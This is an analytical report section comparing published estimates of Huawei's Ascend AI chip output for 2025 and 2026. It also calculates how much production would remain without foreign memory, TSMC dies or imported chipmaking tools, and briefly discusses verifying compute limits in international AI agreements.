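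## Reading published production estimates

Published figures for Huawei's output range from 200,000 to 805,000 chips for 2025, and from about 250,000 to two million for 2026. Much of that spread comes from counting different things, so it helps to check what a figure includes before judging its accuracy.

### A checklist

1. Does it count dies or packages? For a two-die chip, the number of dies is at least twice the number of packages.
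2. Does it count chips made, packaged or shipped? Nvidia had roughly 700,000 H200 chips in stock at the end of 2025, according to a Reuters report that Epoch AI cites in the methodology for its chip-components dataset. A count of chips made would include them, but a count of sales wouldn't.
3. Is it a total for the calendar year or a rate at the end of it? TSMC's advanced packaging capacity grew from about 37,500 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to about 70,000 a year later. Twelve months at the final rate would be 840,000 wafers, while a steady rise between the two gives about 645,000.
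4. Does it cover Huawei or every Chinese designer?
5. Does it include chips with TSMC dies?
6. Does it include chips with foreign memory and, if so, both stockpiled and smuggled memory?
7. Does it remove imported chipmaking tools, or assume that they keep running?

If a source doesn't answer the last three questions, it is safest to assume that its estimate includes the foreign inputs. People who count finished chips or planned shipments usually have no reason to ask where the dies came from.

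It also matters whether a number is a company's target, an analyst's forecast or an estimate made after the year ended. Huawei's targets are useful evidence of what it thinks its suppliers can deliver, but they don't measure actual output.

### The main estimates side by side

Commerce Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler gave the lowest figure in testimony to Congress in June 2025. Bloomberg's figures come from people familiar with Huawei's plans, in a story that Gulf News reprinted as *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* (2025). The Wall Street Journal's figure, as cited by Epoch AI, is Huawei's own expectation. Chris McGuire's December 2025 analysis for CFR uses one set of median assumptions and another set twice as high.

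| Estimate | Figure | Unit | Kind of figure | TSMC dies | Foreign memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department, 2025 | at most 200,000 | packages | forecast of what Huawei could make | not stated | not stated |
| Patel and colleagues, 2025 | 805,000 | packages | forecast of shipments | in; stockpile estimated separately | in |
| Patel and colleagues, 2026 | 250,000–300,000 | packages | forecast of output | not separated | out |
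| Bloomberg, 2026 | 600,000 | packages, 910C only | production target | probably in | in |
| Bloomberg, 2026 | up to 1.6 million | dies | target that includes dies in stock | probably in | doesn't apply |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | 800,000 | packages | estimate after the year ended | in, not separated | in |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 1.5 million | packages | forecast of output | not separated | in, separated by source |
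| Wall Street Journal, 2026 | 1.5 million | packages | shipments Huawei expects | not stated | not stated |
| CFR, 2025 | 400,000 or 800,000 | packages | median or high assumption | in, not separated | not separated |
| CFR, 2026 | 1 million or 2 million | packages | median or high assumption | not separated | not separated |

All these figures are for calendar years and for Huawei alone, although McGuire describes the Commerce figure as covering China. None of them excludes chips made with imported tools.

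### Most of the gap for 2026 is about definitions

Bloomberg's 1.6 million and Epoch AI's 1.5 million look almost the same but differ by a factor of about two. Epoch AI's 1.5 million packages contain three million dies. Bloomberg's 1.6 million dies were meant for 700,000 packages: 600,000 910Cs with two dies each, and 100,000 of a planned chip with four. (The 950DT, the chip that Huawei itself had announced for late 2026, has two.)

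The 950PR accounts for most of the difference between Epoch AI's estimate and Bloomberg's. In September 2025, Bloomberg's sources described two chips for 2026, neither of them the 950PR. In March 2026, the Hong Kong broadcaster RTHK (2026) reported that Huawei planned to ship about 750,000 950PRs that year. Without the 950PR, Epoch AI's estimate falls to 750,000 packages, close to Bloomberg's 700,000. The match is partly luck, because Epoch AI expects fewer 910Cs and more 950DTs than Bloomberg's sources did.

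The Wall Street Journal's total agrees with Epoch AI's but adds little support to it, because both depend on Huawei's plans. Half of Epoch AI's total is the reported plan for 750,000 950PRs, and the Journal's figure is also a Huawei plan. If Huawei falls behind, both will be too high. RTHK's sources expected full-scale shipments of the 950PR to start only in the second half of 2026. Shipping 750,000 chips in those six months would take about 125,000 a month, so a three-month delay would push 375,000 of them into 2027.

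SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI seem much further apart, at 300,000 or fewer and 1.5 million. But Patel and colleagues were forecasting only chips with Chinese HBM, because they expected Huawei to use up its foreign memory by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's comparable figure is 240,000. The rest of its 1.5 million breaks down as follows:

- 750,000 950PRs, which probably don't use HBM at all. Huawei announced this chip ten days after the SemiAnalysis forecast came out.
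- 430,000 910Cs with foreign memory left over from earlier years. This is a real disagreement, about how long the stockpile lasted.
- 80,000 950DTs with newly smuggled memory, which the SemiAnalysis forecast excluded by assuming no smuggling.

A later report is broadly consistent with Epoch AI's view of the 950DT. In September 2026, Outlook Business' *DeepSeek Bets on 160,000 Huawei Chips to Power AI Push* relayed news agency reporting that shortages of parts such as advanced memory could limit 950DT output to the low hundreds of thousands in 2026. Epoch AI's figures for the chip add up to 320,000, which is about the highest number that "low hundreds of thousands" can reasonably describe.

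### The figures for 2025 disagree more deeply

SemiAnalysis's estimate of 805,000 and Epoch AI's estimate of 800,000 are not independent. Epoch AI takes several inputs from SemiAnalysis, including how many wafers CXMT gives to HBM, and both use the same figure of 13 million stockpiled memory stacks. If SemiAnalysis is wrong about Huawei, Epoch AI may well be wrong in the same direction.

Bloomberg's sources put Huawei's 2025 output at up to a million dies. That included about 600,000 dies for 300,000 910Cs, which have two dies each, with 200,000 of the 910Cs for customers and roughly 100,000 for Huawei's own cloud business and possibly some state-linked projects. If the other 400,000 dies went into single-die 910Bs, the total would be 700,000 packages, only 13% below SemiAnalysis's figure. But SemiAnalysis counts 653,000 910Cs, more than twice as many, so Bloomberg's total is about a third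 lower in computing power.

Huawei's statements don't show which account is right. The roughly 300 supernodes it said it had deployed by September 2025 would hold about 115,000 910Cs, which is consistent with both.

The estimates differ less when 2025 and 2026 are added together. Bloomberg's figures total 900,000 910Cs over the two years, and Epoch AI's total 1.04 million, including some made in late 2024. We would expect this if everyone roughly agrees on how much foreign memory Huawei had but not on how quickly Huawei used it. A forecaster who takes the 2025 figure from SemiAnalysis and the 2026 figure from Bloomberg would get 1.25 million 910Cs and count some of that memory twice.

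The Commerce Department's 200,000 is the hardest figure to interpret. It could have several explanations:

- Kessler may have left out chips with TSMC dies. JP Morgan's forecast of Chinese-made dies for 2025 was enough for about 250,000 910Cs after packaging losses.
- He may have been counting only 910Cs for sale to customers, which Bloomberg's sources also put at 200,000.
- He may simply have been too pessimistic. Bloomberg's sources said that Huawei improved its output considerably over the summer, after he testified.

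Patel and colleagues call the number "significantly off the mark". It is almost certainly too low as a count of all Ascends, since even Bloomberg's sources expected 300,000 910Cs alone, but it may be close to correct as a count of Ascends with Chinese dies. Anyone who quotes it as evidence that export controls are working should say which count they mean.

### Errors that spread from one estimate to another

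McGuire writes that SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to complete only 200,000 to 300,000 chips in 2025. The September 2025 SemiAnalysis article gives 805,000 for that year and 250,000 to 300,000 for 2026, so he may have cited the wrong year or used a different SemiAnalysis estimate. He also attributes to SemiAnalysis a figure of up to 1.5 million dies for 2025. The article estimates that SMIC would make enough dies for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. That is about 1.5 million packages but 2.5 million dies, because each 910C contains two.

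McGuire's high case for 2025, 800,000 chips, is closer to other analysts' central case. He presents it as a very aggressive assumption, twice the highest public estimate, but SemiAnalysis had already published that number as its main forecast, and Epoch AI later adopted nearly the same one. This doesn't overturn his argument that Huawei is far behind Nvidia, because he shows that the gap remains large even at 800,000.

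His high case for 2025 is quite ordinary, but the one for 2026 would need a large new supply of foreign memory. It includes a million 910Cs, which would take about ten million HBM stacks after packaging losses. That is nearly as many as Huawei originally stockpiled, and Huawei had used most of those before 2026.

Some estimates don't give chip counts, which makes them harder to check. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s in 2026. A B300 has 6.75 times the 4-bit speed of an Ascend 950. If the Institute for Progress used that measure, its range equals about 420,000 to 1.1 million Ascend 950s.

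The choice of performance measure can matter as much as the chip count. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* puts the American lead in computing power produced in 2026 at 21 to 49 times, depending on whether it uses the 4-bit or the 8-bit speed of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. That comparison assumes no AI chip exports to China and no smuggling. The smuggling assumption probably refers to finished Nvidia chips, so smuggled memory inside an Ascend would still count as Chinese output.

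### What SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI separate

SemiAnalysis separates TSMC's dies from SMIC's, and Epoch AI separates foreign memory from Chinese memory, but neither divides its chip totals both ways.

Patel and colleagues estimate Huawei's stockpile of TSMC dies and SMIC's production separately. They say Huawei's output would have been much lower without the stockpile. But they don't say how many of the 805,000 chips use TSMC dies and how many use SMIC dies, so a reader can't simply subtract one group from the total.

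By contrast, Epoch AI's 2026 estimate assigns every chip to a source of memory, so it is easy to exclude chips with foreign memory. But its 430,000 910Cs could contain dies from either foundry. That matters a great deal to a reader who wants to exclude only chips with foreign logic dies, but not to one who excludes chips with foreign memory, because all the 910Cs drop out anyway.

McGuire notes that the number of 910Bs and 910Cs both fabricated and packaged in China is not publicly known, and suggests that SMIC may have made few or none of them. His evidence is Huawei's roadmap, on which the 950 has less computing power than the 910C it follows. But a poor yield at SMIC would also explain the switch to a weaker chip, so the roadmap is evidence that SMIC's share was low in 2025, but doesn't show that it was zero.

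### Whether any estimate removes imported tools

No published estimate appears to calculate what China's output would be without imported tools. When analysts estimate a single year's output, they assume that the machines already installed in Chinese fabs keep running. When they forecast growth, they also assume that fabs add machines. SemiAnalysis expects SMIC's advanced capacity to keep growing through 2027, which requires additional machines, most of them imported recently or taken from storage.

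The estimates also assume that Chinese fabs can keep maintaining their tools. The U.S. House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that gaps in the controls on servicing let these fabs maintain restricted tools. If Congress closed those gaps, forecasts for later years would need to change even if the fabs kept all their machines.

Research on verifying AI agreements has so far concentrated on detection, although inspectors also need to know what a hidden or isolated fab could make without imported tools. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), for example, proposes watching for new fab construction, restricting fabs' equipment and materials, inspecting them, and using satellite images or electricity use to confirm that a fab has shut down.

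*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) judges that monitoring existing chip production is feasible, with China's emerging domestic supply chain as a caveat. One of the main risks it describes is that a country joins the agreement, builds up its chip industry and then withdraws. That country would keep its imported machines and might lose only their suppliers' support, so an estimate of its output should start from the machines it has installed.

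*How to Catch a GPU* estimates hidden computing power by starting with the 20.2 million chips produced, of which 15.7 million can be traced to the company that owns them. Much of the remaining 4.5 million is probably traceable too, which leaves roughly a million chips that could be in secret clusters.

This method can locate chips that are known to exist, but it can't detect chips made at an unknown fab. The 20.2 million total would not include those chips, so an inspector could trace every chip in it and still miss them. To estimate what an isolated fab could add, an analyst has to start from the Chinese-made machines it might have. For advanced dies, that estimate is currently close to zero.

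### What happens after an input is removed

Estimating China's output without a particular input doesn't show how Huawei would respond to losing it. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues argued that China would have no AI chip industry without foreign HBM. They had ruled out slower memory as a substitute, but Huawei then built the 950PR around what looks like slower memory.

The forecast for chips with Chinese HBM still looks about right, but it was a mistake to treat it as a forecast of everything Huawei could make. Slower memory limits the tasks the 950PR does well, but RTHK's sources said ByteDance and Alibaba planned to order it.

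Chinese HBM may also improve enough to replace foreign supplies. Epoch AI estimates that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei could make almost a million H100-equivalents in 2028. That is slightly more than the 880,000 it expects from all of Huawei's 2026 chips, including those with foreign memory. The 2028 estimate depends on CXMT devoting 20 times as many wafers to HBM that year as at the end of 2025, so production could easily reach that level later. Still, an analyst who removes foreign memory from a 2026 estimate shouldn't apply the same percentage loss to 2028.

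Not all foreign content can be treated as temporary, because imported machines are much harder to replace than imported memory. Huawei's plans could also increase the types of machine it needs. From 2030, it plans to stack logic dies on top of each other in its Ascend chips, which would fit more transistors into the same area without a finer process.

Stacking logic this way requires hybrid bonding, which joins the copper pads of two dies directly instead of with solder. The leading suppliers are foreign. EV Group makes machines that bond whole wafers, and Besi makes machines that bond individual dies. Export controls cover neither kind of machine. According to Epoch AI, Besi made 45% of its sales in China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of that year. Naura showed a Chinese hybrid bonder in March 2026, so China's dependence on foreign bonders may not last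 either. But an Ascend made in 2030 could still need more kinds of imported machines than a 910C, even if it contained no foreign dies or memory.

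## Carrying the removal through for 2025 and 2026

Without foreign memory, Huawei would make about 990,000 Ascend chips in 2026 instead of 1.5 million, with 57% of the computing power. In 2025 it could have made almost none. Without imported chipmaking tools, output in both years would be close to zero.

Each removal in this calculation starts on 1 January of the year in question and leaves everything else in place.

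### The 2026 total, chip by chip

Epoch AI gets its total of 1.5 million by adding four groups of chips, each with its own source of memory.

| Chip | Memory | Packages | H100-equivalents per package | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | ordinary memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 0.505 | 379,000 |
| 910C | foreign HBM | 430,000 | 0.79 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.505 | 121,000 |
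| 950DT | smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 0.505 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | | 880,000 |

An Ascend 950 can do 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second and an H100 can do 1,979 trillion, which gives the ratio of 0.505. The 910C has no native support for 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, so Epoch AI compares its 16-bit speed with the H100's. The 0.79 rate reproduces Epoch AI's total of 880,000. At 0.77, which some analysts use, the total would be about 9,000 lower.

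The market research firm IDC provides a partial check. It counted 572,000 Huawei accelerators shipped in China in the first half of 2026, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). The 950DT wasn't on sale yet, so these were presumably 950PRs and 910-series chips. If Huawei ships the same number in the second half, its 2026 total will be 1.14 million, close to the 1.18 million 950PRs and 910Cs in the table.

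The figure of 320,000 950DTs looks less certain. Huawei said the chip would be available in the fourth quarter, according to Reuters' *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026). To ship them all in that quarter, Huawei would need to ship more than 100,000 a month. Some could be finished in 2026 but shipped in 2027. Those would count towards 2026 production but not towards IDC's 2026 shipments.

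### Removing foreign memory and foreign dies

Without foreign memory, Huawei would lose all the 910Cs and the 80,000 950DTs with smuggled HBM. That would leave 990,000 packages (66% of the total) and about 500,000 H100-equivalents (57% of the computing power). The share of computing power is lower because the 910C is the stronger chip. Huawei's output would fall from 3.8% to 2.2% of the computing power Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2026.

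The share is nearly the same when measured by memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic speed. The 950PR moves 1.6 terabytes a second, the 910C 3.2 and the 950DT 4, so the chips with Chinese memory would have 56% of the combined bandwidth.

Better enforcement against smuggling would achieve much less than removing all foreign memory. If it had stopped all HBM smuggling from the start of 2026, Huawei would have lost only the 80,000 950DTs, or about 5% of its computing power. If smuggling had stopped a year earlier, Huawei could still have made as many chips in 2025 by using more of its stockpile. But in 2026 it would have had 150,000 fewer 910Cs and 80,000 fewer 950DTs, a loss of 18% of its computing power. These numbers depend on Epoch AI's smuggling estimate, which is speculative.

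The effect of removing TSMC's dies depends on how many of the 910Cs need them. Producing 430,000 910Cs takes about 1.08 million logic dies, allowing for packaging losses.

- If Huawei had 440,000 TSMC dies left at the start of the year, as in the baseline stockpile estimate, it would lose about 180,000 910Cs. About 1.32 million packages and 740,000 H100-equivalents would remain.
- If all the dies came from TSMC, it would lose all 430,000 910Cs. That would leave 1.07 million packages and 540,000 H100-equivalents.
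- If SMIC had already made and stored enough dies, it would lose nothing.

SMIC would struggle to replace the missing dies within the year. JP Morgan estimates that it takes eight months to turn a wafer into a finished chip, so only wafers started by the end of April could help. If SMIC's phone chips yield 70%, making 440,000 dies for the 910C in those four months would take about 7,800 wafers a month. That is more than a third of China's advanced output, based on Nikkei's figure.

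Removing both foreign memory and TSMC dies leaves 990,000 packages, the same as removing the memory alone, provided that SMIC makes all the 950's dies. Removing the memory already eliminates all the 910Cs, so removing the TSMC dies as well has no further effect.

How much of the loss is due to dies and how much to memory therefore depends on which is removed first. If memory is removed first, the dies account for none of the 510,000 lost packages. If dies are removed first, they account for anywhere from zero to 430,000.

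### Removing tools, parts and service

Having no new imported tools would have little or no effect on 2026 output, because SMIC had started the wafers for this year's chips by about the end of April, mostly on machines it already had.

The possible exception is Chinese HBM, because CXMT has been expanding production rapidly from a low level. Patel and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that CXMT had not yet installed the tools it needed to convert ordinary memory lines to HBM. In the worst case, CXMT would have stayed at the 5,000 HBM wafers a month it was making at the end of 2025 without new imports. It would have started about 60,000 wafers in time for 2026 chips, compared with about 110,000 if production grew steadily towards 30,000 a month. Huawei would have made about 130,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM instead of 240,000, and its total computing power would have been 6% lower.

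That worst case is unlikely. CXMT stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024, and Patel and colleagues think it can use older bonding machines in place of the restricted ones, which would be slower but not much more expensive.

**No parts or service for installed tools.** Losing this support in January would hardly affect chips finished by December, because most of their wafers would have been started before the removal. If SMIC lost capacity at 15% a year, the number of wafers for 2026's chips would fall by about 1%. Even at 50% a year, it would fall by less than 4%.

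The effect grows in later years. At a 15% annual loss, SMIC would have 87% of its starting capacity for chips finished in 2027, 74% for those finished in 2028 and 54% for those finished in 2030. Ascend output could fall less than capacity if SMIC made fewer phone chips.

**Without any imported tools**, the 950PR would disappear along with the other chips, because SMIC makes the logic dies with imported scanners and CXMT relies on imported machines for both ordinary memory and HBM. Patel and colleagues single out ASML's NXT:1980 scanner as capable of 7nm-class production. The stockpiled TSMC dies don't count either, since TSMC used imported machines to make them.

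If Chinese toolmakers could no longer import components, this year's chip output wouldn't change. Chinese tools already on the line would keep running, and no Chinese immersion scanner was going to help make chips in 2026 anyway.

### Why so little of 2025 remains

The 2025 calculation starts from Patel and colleagues' forecast of 653,000 910Cs and 152,000 other Ascends. If the others are all 910Bs, and each counts as half a 910C, the total is about 580,000 H100-equivalents.

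IDC estimates that Huawei shipped around 812,000 chips in 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market*. This figure helps support the 805,000 total because Epoch AI's similar number relies partly on SemiAnalysis's inputs. It doesn't confirm the split between 910Bs and 910Cs, which affects total computing power.

At an 80% packaging yield, these chips used about 7.3 million HBM stacks. Almost none of the stacks can have been made in China. At the end of 2025, CXMT was devoting about 5,000 wafers a month to HBM. If it had increased steadily to that rate from zero in January, the wafers it started by July would have supplied about 17,000 Huawei 910Cs, or 2% of the year's Ascends. The real number was probably close to zero, since CXMT was still planning to begin mass production of HBM3 in January 2026.

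Huawei had more logic dies in 2025 than it had memory for, so more dies from SMIC wouldn't have increased its Ascend output. Patel and colleagues estimated that it could have made 1.175 million Ascends that year with enough memory for all its dies.

The effect of removing TSMC's dies instead is much less certain. If SMIC made the nearly 2.5 million dies that SemiAnalysis expected, Huawei could still have produced all 805,000 chips. If SMIC made 625,000, the middle of JP Morgan's range, Huawei could have produced 250,000 910Cs, with about a third of the year's computing power. If SMIC made no 910-series dies, which the published teardowns don't rule out, Huawei could have produced none of the chips.

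### What remains in each scenario

| What is removed | Packages, 2025 | H100-equivalents, 2025 | Packages, 2026 | H100-equivalents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 805,000 | 580,000 | 1.5 million | 880,000 |
| Foreign logic dies | 0–805,000 | 0–580,000 | 1.07–1.5 million | 540,000–880,000 |
| Foreign memory | under 20,000 | under 15,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Foreign logic dies and foreign memory | under 20,000 | under 15,000 | up to 990,000 | up to 500,000 |
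| New imported tools | 805,000 | 580,000 | 1.39–1.5 million | 820,000–880,000 |
| Parts and service, at a 15% annual loss | about 800,000 | about 570,000 | about 1.5 million | about 870,000 |
| All imported tools | close to 0 | close to 0 | close to 0 | close to 0 |
| Imported components inside Chinese-made tools | 805,000 | 580,000 | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

With every input available, Huawei's computing power grows by about half from 2025 to 2026. Without foreign memory, it grows from almost nothing to 500,000 H100-equivalents. Most of that growth comes from the 950PR, a chip Huawei designed to avoid the HBM shortage, and much less comes from Chinese HBM.

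### Which results hold up

The near-zero results are the most reliable. To overturn them, someone would have to find a large source of Chinese HBM that isn't evident from CXMT's filings and customers, in the case of 2025, or a complete 7nm-class production line made up entirely of Chinese machines, in the case of a China without any imported tools.

The 57% for 2026 is much less reliable. The next table changes one assumption at a time. The total also changes in some rows, so the last column compares what remains with the total under the same assumption.

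| Assumption for 2026 | Packages without foreign memory | H100-equivalents | Share of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 990,000 | 500,000 | 57% |
| All 910C dies come from TSMC, or all from SMIC | 990,000 | 500,000 | 57% |
| Chinese HBM is enough for only 120,000 950DTs | 870,000 | 440,000 | 54% |
| There is no usable Chinese HBM, and those 950DTs aren't made | 750,000 | 380,000 | 50% |
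| All 950DTs are made, but with foreign HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 | 43% |
| Huawei makes half as many 950PRs | 615,000 | 310,000 | 45% |
| The 950PR's memory is foreign | 240,000 | 120,000 | 14% |

The origin of the 910C's dies makes no difference here, although it has attracted the most attention. It matters only if one removes foreign dies but keeps foreign memory.

**CXMT's HBM output** has a moderate effect, and the evidence points to a number below 240,000. No Chinese company was making HBM in volume in late November, according to *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026). CXMT has sent several Chinese chip designers HBM3E samples, including an updated version meant to improve yields, according to *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026). Samples alone can't supply the 1.4 million stacks Epoch AI's estimate requires from CXMT, though a custom HBM for Huawei might.

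Huawei may also be putting foreign HBM into some of the 950DTs that the base case counts as Chinese. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) cites a report from The Information that Huawei has told some customers its next flagship, the 960DT, will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has asked some to find the memory themselves. This is indirect evidence about the 950DT, but it suggests Huawei doesn't expect enough Chinese HBM soon.

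The price of smuggled memory doesn't rule this out. A Shenzhen broker said one HBM3E unit now costs about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. If a unit is one stack, the four in a 950DT would cost about $16,000. Reuters reports that Huawei now quotes more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a 950DT card, which would leave more than half the price for everything else.

**The 950PR's memory** matters far more than either. If it is foreign, only 14% of the 2026 computing power remains. Huawei calls the memory HiBL 1.0 but hasn't named its maker. A Chinese source is likely, because CXMT would need only about 3% of its wafers to supply 750,000 chips. A teardown could identify the maker of the memory dies.

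Rising prices are weak evidence of where Huawei's memory came from. The 950PR's price rose from roughly 60,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to more than 80,000 by September. Huawei may have been buying scarce foreign memory, but Chinese memory also became more expensive, with CXMT's prices rising by roughly 57% in the first quarter alone, according to Wang and colleagues.

The number of 910Cs changes the percentage of output that remains without foreign memory, but not the amount, which is 500,000 H100-equivalents. With the 600,000 910Cs in the Huawei plan relayed by IEEE ComSoc, total output would exceed a million H100-equivalents, and 49% of it would remain.

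The conversion rate has a similar effect. CFR cites DeepSeek researchers who found that the 910C performs 60% as well as an H100, well below the 79% its specifications imply. Using 0.6 for the 910C alone would raise the remaining share from 57% to 63%. But the 950 probably also falls short of its specifications, and if both chips fall short by the same proportion, the share stays at 57%.

Without foreign memory, Huawei would keep about half of its 2026 computing power if the 950PR's memory is Chinese, and at most about a seventh if it isn't.

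### Adding Cambricon and other designers

Including Chinese designers besides Huawei roughly doubles the number of chips in 2025 but adds much less computing power. IDC counted 1.65 million cards from Chinese vendors that year, about 840,000 of them from companies other than Huawei. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head shipped about 265,000, and Cambricon and Baidu's Kunlunxin shipped around 116,000 each.

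In ChinaTalk's count of chips sold to date, Huawei accounts for about half the packages but 77% of the computing power. A typical chip from another Chinese designer is therefore about 30% as powerful as a typical Huawei Ascend, or roughly 0.2 H100-equivalents. At that rate, the other companies' chips add about 170,000 H100-equivalents to Huawei's 580,000 in 2025.

IDC's market shares for the first half of 2026 imply that T-Head, Cambricon, Kunlunxin and Hygon together shipped about 380,000 chips. If these four accounted for the same proportion of non-Huawei shipments as in 2025, all of Huawei's Chinese rivals shipped about 550,000 in that half, or 1.1 million a year at that pace.

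DIGITIMES forecasts that Chinese vendors will make 2.12 million high-end accelerators in 2026, more than half of them from Huawei. That leaves fewer than 1.06 million for the other vendors, or about 620,000 if Huawei makes the full 1.5 million. Those 0.6 million to 1.1 million chips add 120,000 to 220,000 H100-equivalents, which brings the Chinese total to between 1.0 million and 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

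Cambricon will probably account for less of this than its target of 500,000 chips suggests. It shipped about 100,000 chips in the first half, based on its 5% share in IDC's data, so it would need to ship 400,000 in the second half to meet the target. Popa notes that its latest sales missed expectations as chip supply tightened. Doubling its first-half shipments gives 200,000 chips for the year, or about 40,000 H100-equivalents at the average conversion rate for Huawei's rivals.

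Shipments can also rise without an increase in production. Reuters reports that Iluvatar CoreX, a smaller designer, is doubling its deliveries to ByteDance to 100,000 chips this year, partly by diverting chips it had reserved for its own use.

These additions mostly disappear when foreign memory is removed. IDC classifies chips by designer, so its counts don't show where the dies or memory came from. However, Reuters' sources said that Chinese chipmakers have relied increasingly on the grey market for HBM. Epoch AI attributes 75% of CXMT's 2026 HBM to Huawei, which leaves about 350,000 stacks for everyone else. At four stacks per chip and an 80% packaging yield, that is enough for 70,000 chips. These would add 14,000 H100-equivalents if they performed like the average chip from Huawei's rivals, or 35,000 if each matched an Ascend 950.

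Without foreign memory, China's total in 2026 would be only 3% to 7% higher than Huawei's alone. Rivals' chips that use ordinary Chinese memory would raise that total, but there appears to be no public count of them.
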